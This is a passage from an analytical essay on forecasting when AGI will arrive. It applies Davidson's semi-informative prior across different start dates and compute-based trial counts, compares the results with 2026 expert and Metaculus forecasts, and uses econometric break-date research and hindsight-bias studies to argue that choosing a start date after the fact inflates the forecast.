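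*New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that the second wait will be short. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they could now give a new method enormous amounts of computation immediately. If the median for the second wait is one year, the chance of AGI rises to 16% by 2030 and 51% by 2040. *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that a future paradigm might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence, though it describes this belief as unusual.

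The essay also argues that laboratories won't pursue new paradigms while scaling works, and that if it stopped working they would need only a few months to try existing ideas. This prediction of what they would do is a guess. Some developers have already replaced most of the attention in their models while scaling continued, so they don't always wait for problems before changing the design. But those were changes within the existing approach and don't show that anyone has a replacement for it ready.

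In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, a reader objects that people expect AGI so soon only because language models have succeeded. Without that success, the reader sees no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm in the next five or ten years, since neuroscience is already an old field. The objection points to a weakness in the Lindy argument, which estimates the wait for another advance as big as the transformer. If language models are a dead end, the transformer was an advance of that size that didn't lead to AGI, and the next one might not either. The sceptic is waiting for the first paradigm that does lead to AGI, which people have been looking for since 1956. Counting from then, Lindy's Law gives a 17% chance that it appears by 2040. With a further median wait of 19 years between that paradigm and AGI, the chance of AGI by 2040 is about 4%, close to the result from Davidson's central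 inputs.

Someone who thinks the right regime hasn't begun could therefore consistently put the probability of AGI by 2040 anywhere from 4% to about 50%. The low end requires confidence that nothing since 1956, including neural networks, was on the right path. That seems hard to defend, since both LeCun and Marcus expect deep learning to contribute.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.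 Davidson's definition, by contrast, allows no extra cost.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that it would happen. If it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' median probabilities gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Davidson's overall forecast from 2021 gave about 11% by 2050, according to Epoch AI's summary.

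No count from 1956 can reproduce the panel's 20%, because even with h at zero the chance of AGI by the end of 2039 is only 16%. Counting from 2012 requires an h of 38, and counting from 2020 an h of 46, so a late start date can match the panel if h is close to Davidson's optimistic limit. For later dates, the same inputs give 32% by 2050 and 58% before 2100, well below the panel's 40% and 80%. The experts evidently expect the yearly chance of AGI to rise as work continues, while the formula lowers it after each year without AGI.

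Survey respondents predict what other panellists will agree on, so their answers aren't quite forecasts of AGI itself. Survey designers often use such third-person questions to get franker answers, as a comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out, but a panel might take years to agree that an existing system was AGI.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expect AGI much sooner. In the second half of 2026 they gave a median of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. Forecasts there can move quickly. In October 2025 the median for the same question was June 2033, as shown on the page for a weaker version, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

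None of the three late dates can produce the newer forecast, whatever the value of h. Even counting from 2020 with h at zero gives only 40% by the end of 2030. To get 50%, h and n have to add up to four, as they would for someone who used Laplace's rule and started counting at the end of 2023. Those inputs also give a 25% chance by April 2028 and a 75% chance by the end of 2038, which is fairly close to the rest of the Metaculus forecast. Probably few forecasters reasoned this way, but they would need a start that recent if elapsed time were their only evidence.

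Metaculus also defines AGI differently from Davidson, who would accept a collection of narrow systems. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the Metaculus criteria, requires a single unified system that can reliably pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who are trying to catch it out. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the Metaculus definition requires robotics, which is lagging, but leaves out long projects and original scientific insight. A system could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI.

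The definition alone can't explain the optimism. In 2022, before ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters using the Metaculus definition gave a median estimate of a 25% chance by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours. In the 2026 forecasts, the experts give AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039, while the Metaculus forecasters give it 75% by late 2036. A disagreement about when deep learning started can't explain that gap, because moving the start from 2012 to 2020 changes the chance of AGI by 2040 by at most 20 percentage points, and by that much only if h is zero.

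## AGI by 2030 from each date, counting in training compute

Counting in years gives 2013 the same weight as 2025, although the largest known training run grew about a billionfold between AlexNet and 2025. If progress towards AGI comes mainly from training larger systems, the runs of 2025 were far more serious attempts at it than those of 2013. Davidson's compute trials allow for this by replacing years with 1% increases in the compute of the largest run so far, each counted as one trial. A year in which that compute grows fivefold contains about 160 trials, and a year in which it grows by half contains about 40.

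The formula m/(h + n + m) still applies. Equal percentage rises are equal steps on a logarithmic scale, so h, n and m can all be measured in orders of magnitude, with one order of magnitude equal to about 231 trials. If h is 3, then at the start date AGI seemed 50% likely to arrive by the time the record had grown a thousandfold.

### Why a trial is a percentage

Davidson adapts a standard economic model of research:

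dA/dt = δ A^φ dC/dt

Here A is the level of AI technology, C is the compute record, δ is a constant, and φ describes how much earlier progress helps or hinders later work. If φ is below 1, A grows roughly in proportion to C^(1/(1 − φ)), so 1% more compute improves the technology by the same percentage at any scale. Davidson assumes that each 1% improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He keeps φ below 1 because the number of researchers grew exponentially in the twentieth century while technology improved at a fairly steady rate. If φ were 1 or more, progress would have accelerated.

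Counting each fixed amount of compute as a trial instead would give absurd results. A 400-fold rise in the record would contain 399 times as many trials as all earlier growth, making AGI almost certain unless h was enormous.

Ideally, Davidson would count all the compute used in AI research, but that is harder to measure than the largest training run. Counting only record training runs can miss research effort. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments. Because its final run did not set a record, GPT-5 added no trials by Davidson's measure.

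### The training runs

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10^17 | 9.0 |
| Large transformer (2017) | 2.3 × 10^19 | 7.3 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | about 2 × 10^23 | 3.4 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3.2 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 0 |

The AlexNet figure is consistent with the others. OpenAI found a 300,000-fold rise in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which Carey (2018) discusses in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. That rise would put AlexNet at about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, and using this figure instead changes the forecasts by less than a percentage point.

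The last row is more doubtful. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's language model Grok 4 as the largest known training run. But the estimate had already appeared a year earlier in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), and developers often keep their figures secret. Epoch AI infers some of them from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. The record has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth has continued, someone will have trained a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026.

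### The forecasts

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times Grok 4's compute, so m is 2.6. With AlexNet as the starting point and h at 3, the chance of AGI by 2030 is 2.6/(3 + 9 + 2.6), or 18%. The same formula gives the other results. These calculations count every run up to Grok 4 as a failure and assume that someone carries out the larger run.

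| Count starts from | h = 3 | h = 10 | h = 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 18% | 12% | 7% |
| Large transformer (2017) | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 29% | 16% | 8% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 30% | 16% | 8% |

The last column comes from Davidson's central inputs. At the 4.3% annual growth he assumes for a typical research field, his median wait of 299 years amounts to about 18 doublings of the total research done. He converts research into compute using an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ImageNet score 44-fold in seven years, which is equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of compute. AI researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so he counts one doubling of research as about five doublings of compute. The 18 doublings of research therefore equal about 91 doublings of compute, or 27 orders of magnitude.

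Converting his optimistic first-trial probability of 1/100 gives an h of 9, close to the middle column. The start date matters most when h is 3, but an h of 3 also requires the most generous assumptions about compute. A forecaster has to value a doubling of compute about as highly as a doubling of all the research done so far, and also start from a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/300.

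The forecasts are too high if someone has already secretly trained a larger model than Grok 4 and it wasn't AGI. The extra compute moves from m to n, as a failed year does. With an unreported run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP and h = 3, the chance of AGI by 2030 falls from 18% to 12% counting from AlexNet, and from 30% to 19% counting from GPT-3.

### What h means from different dates

When trials are measured in compute and h is fixed, the start date greatly changes how much compute AGI is expected to need. If trials are counted from AlexNet with an h of 3, AGI has an even chance of arriving by 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than Davidson's minimum for running and debugging a brain-sized system. If they are counted from GPT-3 with the same h, the halfway point is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Grok 4's training compute. Someone who thinks AGI requires a particular amount of compute should therefore use a lower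 h for a later start date.

Davidson offers two biological estimates of that amount. A human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years, and the evolutionary total he uses for his cautious guess is 10^41 FLOP. The next table takes each estimate in turn as the training compute by which AGI had an even chance of arriving.

| Even chance of AGI by | From AlexNet | From the transformer | From GPT-3 |
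|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 15% | 18% | 41% |
| 10^41 FLOP | 7% | 8% | 11% |

The start date now has a larger effect, because a later date reduces both h and n. But the 41% requires a forecaster in 2020 to have given AGI an even chance of arriving with only about three times GPT-3's compute, an assumption nearly as optimistic as Laplace's rule.

The start date can also have no effect on the forecast. Davidson considers spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between a minimum and a maximum. If AGI is certain to arrive by 10^41 FLOP, 14.3 orders of magnitude were left after Grok 4, and AGI has an 18% chance of arriving within the next 2.6. The chance is the same whether the range began at AlexNet or GPT-3, because failure only rules out the part already covered. If the forecaster reserves 20% for AGI needing more than the maximum, as Davidson does, the chance is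 13% from AlexNet and 14% from GPT-3. It is therefore much more useful to be confident about the upper limit on the compute needed than about the start date.

### Why 2017 appears twice

If trials are counted by record training runs, 2017 and 2020 are almost the same start date. The transformer didn't set a record for training compute in 2017. AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, used about 9,000 times as much as the large transformer. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, a comparison Sevilla and colleagues credit to a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov. The three years between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 therefore contain about 41 trials, roughly as many as three months of fivefold annual growth.

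Between the transformer's own run and GPT-3's, however, there are about four orders of magnitude, or 960 trials.

Davidson's definition covers the largest run of any kind, so it supports counting AlphaGo Zero. But someone who starts in 2017 because of the transformer has good reason to exclude a Go-playing program that didn't use one. They can instead count transformer runs alone, though much of the early growth in those runs was catching up with the compute DeepMind had already used on Go. It is debatable whether those early runs were new attempts at AGI.

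One problem with the record is that it implies almost no attempts at AGI in 2018 and 2019, even though BERT and GPT-2 came out in those years. According to Epoch AI, AlphaGo Zero and another version of AlphaGo were the first runs above 10^23 FLOP, and the next of similar size was Google's chatbot Meena in 2020. When h is 3, choosing between these two ways of starting in 2017 changes the forecast by nine percentage points, while choosing between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 changes it by less than one.

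### How large a run is possible by 2030?

Forecasts of the largest training run have been too low before. Davidson's cautious scenario for 2036 works out to about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, which Grok 4 nearly reached in 2025. His aggressive scenario, in which a single run costs $100 billion, works out to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP by 2036, only a few times what Epoch AI thinks feasible by 2030.

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis looked at four possible limits, considering electricity both at a single site and across several.

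| Limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Supply of AI chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within each training step | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Electricity is likely to be the first constraint. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B required about 27 megawatts of capacity, and a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expects chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. With those changes, the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together were using an average of about 20 gigawatts at the time.

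These are estimates of what is technically possible, and it is uncertain whether anyone will spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. If the largest run by 2030 is ten times smaller, at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, m falls to 1.6. With h at 3, the chance of AGI then drops from 18% to 12% counting from AlexNet, and from 30% to 21% counting from GPT-3. With h at 10, the chances for this smaller run are 8% and 11%. With h at 3, a run of 2 × 10^30 FLOP, at the top of the range for electricity across several sites, would raise the chances to 23% and 37%.

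A later projection is slightly more optimistic. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models at the time of writing. If that means 1,000 times Grok 4, the chances with h at 3 are 20% and 33%.

### If growth slows after 2030

The record for training compute cannot keep growing fivefold a year for long. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest runs can grow faster than the supply of chips by using a bigger share of it, which *AI in 2030* puts at about 2.5% while a run is in progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the supply 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year, and after a little more than five years a single run would need every AI chip in the world.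 Developers could also make runs longer, but Epoch AI doubts that they will let one last more than a year.

Slower growth in training compute means fewer trials per year. The next table shows the chance of AGI by 2040 with h at 3, assuming a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. In its last row, spending stops rising and computing gets cheaper at the rate Davidson assumed, a hundredfold over 16 years.

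| Growth in the largest run after 2030 | From AlexNet | From GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 44% | 61% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 35% | 51% |
| Cheaper computing only | 24% | 38% |

In the last case, counting from GPT-3, 30 of the 38 percentage points fall before the end of 2030. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the chance that it arrives in 2031 is 1.4%, compared with about 7% in the first year after Grok 4. Most of that drop comes from the smaller number of trials, and the rest from the extra failures. The forecast for the 2030s therefore depends more on how much developers spend than on when deep learning began.

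Davidson's own central forecast has a milder version of this pattern. It rises only from 8% by 2036 to 20% by 2100, partly because he assumes that growth in AI research slows after 2036 and that spending on the largest training run stops rising.

### Compute is only one input

A larger training run doesn't by itself supply new algorithms, better data or people with good ideas. *AI in 2030* argues that the most important algorithms are those that make more compute useful, and that compute limits progress more than data does. But it says that abilities could improve faster than it predicts if compute isn't the bottleneck. It also says that nobody knows how much more scaling AGI would take, which makes h uncertain.

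Forecasts can also count researcher-years instead of training compute. Under Davidson's central assumption of 11% annual growth, each calendar year counts as about two and a half years in an ordinary field. If 2026 ends without AGI, the chance of AGI by 2030 is 2.9% counting from 2012 and 3.1% counting from 2020, using a median of 299 ordinary years. Counting compute, with h at 27, gives 7% and 8%. A forecaster who thinks researchers matter more than compute should therefore give AGI by 2030 a lower chance and care even less about the start date.

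Davidson gives equal weight to counts in years, researcher-years and compute before he adjusts for failures. For the three late dates, the resulting average is about a 4% chance of AGI by 2030 with his central inputs. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, it is about 8% counting from 2012 and 10% counting from 2020. All these averages would be lower if a training run larger than Grok 4's has already failed to produce AGI.

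## Whether choosing the date afterwards builds hindsight into the prior

People propose 2012, 2017 and 2020 as start dates because they know what AlexNet, the transformer and GPT-3 led to. Davidson's prior is supposed to leave that knowledge out. If the start date depends on that knowledge, the forecast is no longer a prior in his sense, and anyone who then adjusts it for recent progress may count the same evidence twice.

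### The isolation test

The isolated person Davidson imagines has seen nothing since 1956 except the yearly bulletins, and so has never heard of AlexNet or GPT-3. This suggests testing any start date by asking whether that person could have picked it.

The year 1956 passes, since the Dartmouth organisers announced their aim at the time. The year 2000 passes too, because it depends only on the price of computing and an estimate of the brain's computing power, and neither of those is an achievement of AI. The later dates do worse:

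- **2012:** The bulletins would show the computation in large training runs growing faster from about 2010, but no jump when AlexNet appeared.
- **2017:** They would show AlphaGo Zero's record but not the transformer, which used far less computation.
- **2020:** GPT-3 would appear as a record only slightly above AlphaGo Zero's, after three quiet years.

Someone working from the bulletins might well decide that something changed around 2010 or 2015, but would have no reason to pick 2017 or 2020.

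A date that fails the test could still be the right one, because failing only means that the forecaster used evidence about what AI systems achieved. Davidson's own forecast also uses evidence. He notes that it is technically a posterior (a probability updated on evidence), because it accounts for the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020.

Which evidence a forecaster includes matters more. Davidson leaves out both the breakthroughs and the fact that the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI when he wrote. He lists the second omission as a weakness because it makes his near-term forecasts too high. A forecaster who starts the count in 2020 because of GPT-3 includes its successes but leaves out its failures, such as its inability to spell words backwards.

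The resulting error can only raise the forecast, because a later start date removes failures. The rise is negligible when h is 299 but large under Laplace's rule, so the objection is serious mainly for forecasters who also use a small h. They often chose the small h because of the same breakthroughs.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a forecaster initially puts 10% on a fast regime and 90% on a slow one, then decides that GPT-3's success was five times as likely under the fast regime as under the slow one. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the fast regime rise from 1:9 to 5:9, or 36%. If the forecaster then counts GPT-3 again, the odds rise to 25:9, or 74%, without any new evidence.

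Suppose the fast regime starts in 2020 with h at 19, and the slow regime is Davidson's central case. If these percentages are the weights at the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by 2040 is 7% before counting GPT-3, 15% after counting it once and 27% after counting it twice.

A forecaster can count the same evidence twice without meaning to. For example, they hear that GPT-3 changed everything, so they start the count in 2020 and choose a low h. They get 36% for 2040 and describe it as an outside view that ignores how good current systems are. They then raise the number because current systems are good, although this evidence already influenced their choice of start date. Davidson tells readers to adjust his prior for other evidence afterwards, but that advice assumes the evidence isn't already in the prior.

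Partial overlap between pieces of evidence is harder to spot. It is fair to count both GPT-3 and a model released in 2026, since they are not the same evidence. But better models would be expected after GPT-3 whether it opened a fast regime or scaling merely works for a while. Once GPT-3 is counted, the newer model might therefore be only 1.5 times likelier under the fast regime, which would raise the 36% to 45%. Treating it as a fresh fivefold update would give 74% again.

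### Restarting after every breakthrough

Under Laplace's rule, someone forecasting four years after the start date gives the same chance of AGI in the next ten years, whichever start date they use. With four failures, ten years to go and an h of 1, that chance is 10/(1 + 4 + 10), or 67%.

| Count restarts at the end of | Forecast made at the end of | 67% chance of AGI by the end of |
|---|---|---|
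| 2012 | 2016 | 2026 |
| 2017 | 2021 | 2031 |
| 2020 | 2024 | 2034 |

The first window closes at the end of 2026. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, that won't by itself discredit the forecast, since a forecast of 67% should fail a third of the time. But a forecaster who has since moved the start date to 2020 won't count this as a miss. They will say that 2012 was the wrong date, and their current forecast will be just as high as the one that failed.

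Restarting the count makes the record of Laplace's rule much worse when its forecasts are taken together. Someone who used the rule from the end of 2012 and restarted at the end of 2017, 2020 and 2024 would have had four stretches of five, three, four and two years. The rule's probabilities of no AGI in those stretches were 1/6, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/3, which multiply to 1 in 360. Without restarts, the rule would have given the same fourteen years without AGI a probability of 1 in 15. Each restart also dropped the earlier years without AGI from the count, and those years would have shown how poor the record was.

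With a higher h, the harm from restarting takes longer to appear. When h is 19, the restarting forecaster gave fourteen years without AGI a 51% chance and the steady one gave it 58%, so the outcome so far is not very surprising for either. But if the restarts come every four years, the restarting forecaster gives a century without AGI less than a 1% chance, compared with 16% for the steady one. After such a century, the restarting forecaster would still give AGI about a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, because they would never have counted more than four failures. The steady forecaster would give it 8%.

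The candidate dates also leave out breakthroughs that led to little progress. In the early 1980s many people had high hopes for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. A forecaster who restarted the count at the end of 1980 because of them would, at the end of 1984, have given AGI a 67% chance of arriving by the end of 1994. Nobody now suggests 1980 as a start date, but a test of a rule for choosing start dates has to include all the dates the rule would have picked at the time.

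A forecaster who restarts the clock may be right that a breakthrough makes old failures irrelevant, but the earlier restarts should then count as evidence. If the regimes of 2012 and 2017 were real and each gave way to another before producing AGI, they suggest that new regimes tend not to be the last one. If they were not real, they are evidence of how often people mistake a good year for a new regime. Once the regimes starting in 2012, 2017 and 2020 have all been superseded without producing AGI, applying Laplace's rule to the regimes themselves gives the next one a 1/5 chance of producing it. This estimate is rough, but it falls each time another regime fails to produce AGI.

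### How economists dealt with break dates

Economists had a very similar argument about when an economy's behaviour changes, and they worked out how much difference it makes to choose the date after seeing the data.

The original question was whether shocks to an economy are permanent. After a recession, output may return to its old trend or stay permanently below it. In the second case, statisticians say the series has a unit root. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser examined 14 long-running American series, such as output and employment, and could not rule out a unit root in 13 of them.

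In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) argued that two unusual events had distorted the results of the standard tests. He allowed for a single drop in the level of each series at the crash of 1929, and for slower growth after the oil shock of 1973 in a separate series of post-war output. With the break included, he rejected a unit root in 11 of the 14 series. He concluded that most shocks other than those two events had been temporary.

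Perron treated the dates 1929 and 1973 as given. He was open about this, and made his conclusion conditional on regarding the two events as coming from outside the process he was modelling. But he knew about those dates because he knew how the economy had behaved, and a test that treats the date as fixed in advance doesn't allow for that.

Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, measured the effect. Using American output from 1948 to 1987, he calculated a statistic for nearly every quarter that is large if the trend seems to change there. The largest value was 6.14, for the first quarter of 1950. According to standard tables, a value above 3.1 should occur only 5% of the time if the trend never changed. Five separate peaks exceeded 3.1, in 1950, 1965, 1973, 1980 and 1981.

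He then generated 1,000 artificial histories in which the trend never changed and ran the same search on each. For output that fluctuates around a steady trend, the next table gives the value a statistic has to exceed to count as evidence of a break at the 5% level.

| How the researcher picks the date | 5% critical value |
|---|---|
| In advance, using the standard table | 3.1 |
| In advance, near the middle of the period, using the simulations | 5.5 |
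| Largest value between 1973 and 1978 | 7.3 |
| Largest value in the 1970s | 8.2 |
| Largest value anywhere | 10.2 |

The rise from 3.1 to 5.5 happens because the standard table is a poor guide for this kind of data. The rest of the increase, above 5.5, comes from choosing the date after seeing the data. The apparent break in 1950 is significant at the 0.5% level if the date was fixed beforehand, but once the calculation allows for the search for a date, a statistic that large appears in more than 40% of histories with no break.

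Christiano also calculated how often a researcher would wrongly find a break by picking the date with the largest statistic but using critical values meant for a date fixed in advance. The error rate was 65% to 72%, depending on how Christiano generated the histories, instead of the intended 5%. Searching only the six years from 1973 to 1978 still gave an error rate of 17% to 20%.

That last figure is relevant to anyone who says they have considered only 2012, 2017 and 2020. Christiano points out that a researcher may have looked at just a few dates because someone who had looked at the whole series suggested them. The short list is then the result of a long search. AI forecasters get their list in much the same way, from colleagues and histories of the field that have already picked out the years when things went well.

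In *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock*, Zivot and Andrews (1992) reanalysed Perron's data with a test that estimates the break date instead of taking it as given. The evidence against a unit root became weaker for many series, though stronger for several. According to *Unit Root Tests and Structural Breaks* (Glynn, Perera and Verma, 2007), Zivot and Andrews could reject a unit root at the 5% level in only 3 of 13 series (industrial production, nominal output and real output), so 3 of Perron's 11 rejections held. A later study that allowed for two breaks in each series raised the number to five.

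In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, Andrews (1993) explained why the ordinary critical values fail for a wide class of models when a test searches for the break date. If nothing changed, there is no break date for the standard theory to treat as fixed, and the largest of many test statistics follows a different distribution from any single one. Tests that search for the date therefore need higher critical values.

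Perron's defence that the crash and the oil shock came from outside the process is harder to apply to AGI, because AI researchers produced AlexNet and GPT-3. We would expect seventy years of research to yield some striking advances whether AGI was near or far, just as an economy with no change in trend still has good and bad decades. So a striking advance in 2012 is weaker evidence of a new regime than it seems to someone who chose that date because of the advance.

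Choosing the date afterwards is also a worse problem for AI than for output data, which can show a break even against a high critical value. The record of attempts at AGI consists entirely of failures, so it can't show that the chance of success rose in 2012 or any other year. No critical value can correct for that, so the case for a start date has to come from other evidence about AI.

The economists' dispute also shows the risk of never moving the date. Perron showed that if a trend breaks once and the researcher ignores it, the standard tests keep giving the wrong answer however much data is added. Similarly, a forecaster who insists on starting in 1956 will be too pessimistic if the old failures were irrelevant. Christiano accepted a similar risk in his own method, since a critical value of 10.2 protects against false breaks but will probably miss some real ones.

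### Remembering what one would have thought

A careful forecaster might try to avoid all this by imagining themselves back in 2012 and asking how much AlexNet should have changed their forecast then. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found in 1975 that people are bad at this. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, he had people read a short account of a little-known 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what happened. The other groups made the same estimates after being told that one of the outcomes had occurred, with each group told a different one.

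People who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. People told of some other outcome gave higher estimates for that one instead, so the passage could seem to point to whichever ending the reader believed. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, but their estimates were still too high.

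Going from 34% to 57% multiplies the odds of a British win by about two and a half, as would seeing evidence that much likelier if the British were going to win than if they weren't. The same multiplier would raise a 10% probability of a fast regime to 22%. There is no reason to expect exactly that effect here, since Fischhoff's readers knew almost nothing about the war, while AI forecasters know a great deal about AI. Forecasters also don't yet know whether or when AGI will arrive. But they do know that deep learning kept working for more than a decade after AlexNet, which makes it easy to believe that its success in 2012 was an obvious sign of what was coming.

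### 2024 joins the list

The list of possible start dates is still growing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A forecaster who treated this speedup as the start of a new regime and counted from the end of 2024 would have two failures by the end of 2026. Laplace's rule would then give AGI a 57% chance by 2030 and an 82% chance by 2040. With h at 19, the chances would be 16% and 40%. With h at 299, they would be 1.3% and 4.4%, the same as when counting from 2020.

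Another series shows how much depends on where a trend begins. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person needs for it, before a system fails half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports how fast this length has been doubling:

| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 197 days | 3.6-fold |
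| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR's March 2026 correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, so the fastest rate is probably somewhat too high. After a year at the 2024 rate, the tasks would be almost five times as long as after a year at the 2019 rate. Progress may really have sped up, and someone forecasting AI a year ahead has good reason to favour recent data. But the shortest fit uses the fewest models, and a trend will usually look steep if someone chooses to start it where the line begins to look steeper.

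Both results describe what AI systems can do, so the isolated person wouldn't see either. They are evidence for a forecast, possibly strong evidence, but using them to set the start date of a prior raises the same problem as using GPT-3, with even less time for the failures to correct a mistake.

### Counting the evidence once

The simplest reply to the objection is that forecasters should use what they know. Someone who believes that GPT-3 made AGI more likely shouldn't forecast as if they had been isolated from AI research for seventy years. On this view, a forecaster can choose 2020 as the start date, provided they call the result a posterior and don't adjust it for GPT-3 again.

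This avoids double counting and makes the forecaster state how strong the evidence is, which is useful because the evidence is often weaker than it first seems. In the earlier example, GPT-3 was five times as likely under a fast regime as under a slow one, which raised the probability from 10% to 36%. If decades of research would probably have produced something as impressive in a slow regime too, the ratio might be only two, and the probability would rise to 18%.

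But the forecaster still has to estimate that ratio after seeing how things turned out, which is where Fischhoff's subjects went wrong. Calling the forecast a posterior also gives up much of the appeal of Davidson's prior, which is useful partly because it is separate from judgements about current systems, so a reader can compare the two. A posterior that already contains those judgements can't be used to check them. The label also doesn't prevent restarting, since a forecaster can honestly announce a new posterior, with a new start date, after every breakthrough.

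### Choosing dates by inputs

Another remedy is to accept only start dates that someone could have defined beforehand by a rule about research inputs. Davidson's late dates meet this test because he counts either from when brain-scale computing became affordable or from the first training run above 10^21 FLOP. A forecaster could have written down either rule before AlexNet and waited for the date to arrive.

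Defining the start by a threshold would prevent it from being reset, because a threshold is crossed only once. It would also remove the temptation to pick the year with the most exciting paper. This standard would rule out 2017 and 2020, but it could allow a date around 2010 or 2012 if that date were based on the faster growth of training runs.

Nobody committed to these thresholds in advance, though. Davidson published his in 2021, when everyone in the field knew how well large neural networks worked, and a forecaster who wanted a start date in the deep learning era could get one by adjusting the hardware assumptions. Forecasters can rule this out by choosing the brain estimate and the budget for reasons unrelated to the date they produce, and by reporting what happens when they change. A rule based only on researchers and computation also leaves out better ideas, so it would miss the transformer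 even if that was what made AGI possible.

### Averaging with weights fixed in advance

A forecaster can also average over several start dates instead of choosing one. Averaging over 2012, 2017 and 2020 doesn't remove the hindsight, because the forecaster chose those years for what happened in them.

A cleaner version assumes that the right regime was equally likely to have started at the end of any year from 1956 to 2025, so 2012, 2017 and 2020 each get a weight of 1/70, the same as 1963 or 1988. Setting these weights requires no knowledge of AlexNet or anything else AI has achieved. With h at 19, and after adjusting the weights for the failures so far, the results compare with single start dates as follows.

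| Start date | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 4% | 14% |
| Any year from 1956 to 2025, equally likely | 9% | 26% |
| 2012 | 11% | 30% |
| 2020 | 14% | 36% |

So a forecaster who uses an h of 19 can come close to the 2012 forecast without knowing that anything happened in 2012. Knowing about AlexNet adds four percentage points to the chance of AGI by 2040, and knowing about GPT-3 adds ten. These differences are a fair measure of how much hindsight the choice of date adds to the forecast, at least at this value of h.

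One weakness of the average is that it assumes the right regime has already begun. Reserving an initial 20% for the possibility that it won't begin until after 2040 cuts the chance of AGI by 2040 from 26% to 16%, because each year without AGI makes that possibility more likely. A more important weakness is that the average still uses an h of 19, and hindsight encourages people to expect so short a wait. Someone who spreads the start date evenly but sets h by looking at GPT-3 still builds hindsight into the prior through h.

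### Using forecasts from the time

One possible source of an unbiased h is what people said when the methods were new. AI researchers were surveyed close to each of the three dates, and their median answers can supply h directly. The table uses the 2012–2013 survey for 2012, the 2016 survey for 2017, and the 2019 and 2022 surveys, which agree, for 2020.

| Count starts at the end of | Median forecast from around then | h | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 |
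|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2040 | 28 | 9% | 25% |
| 2017 | 2061 | 44 | 7% | 21% |
| 2020 | 2060 | 40 | 8% | 23% |

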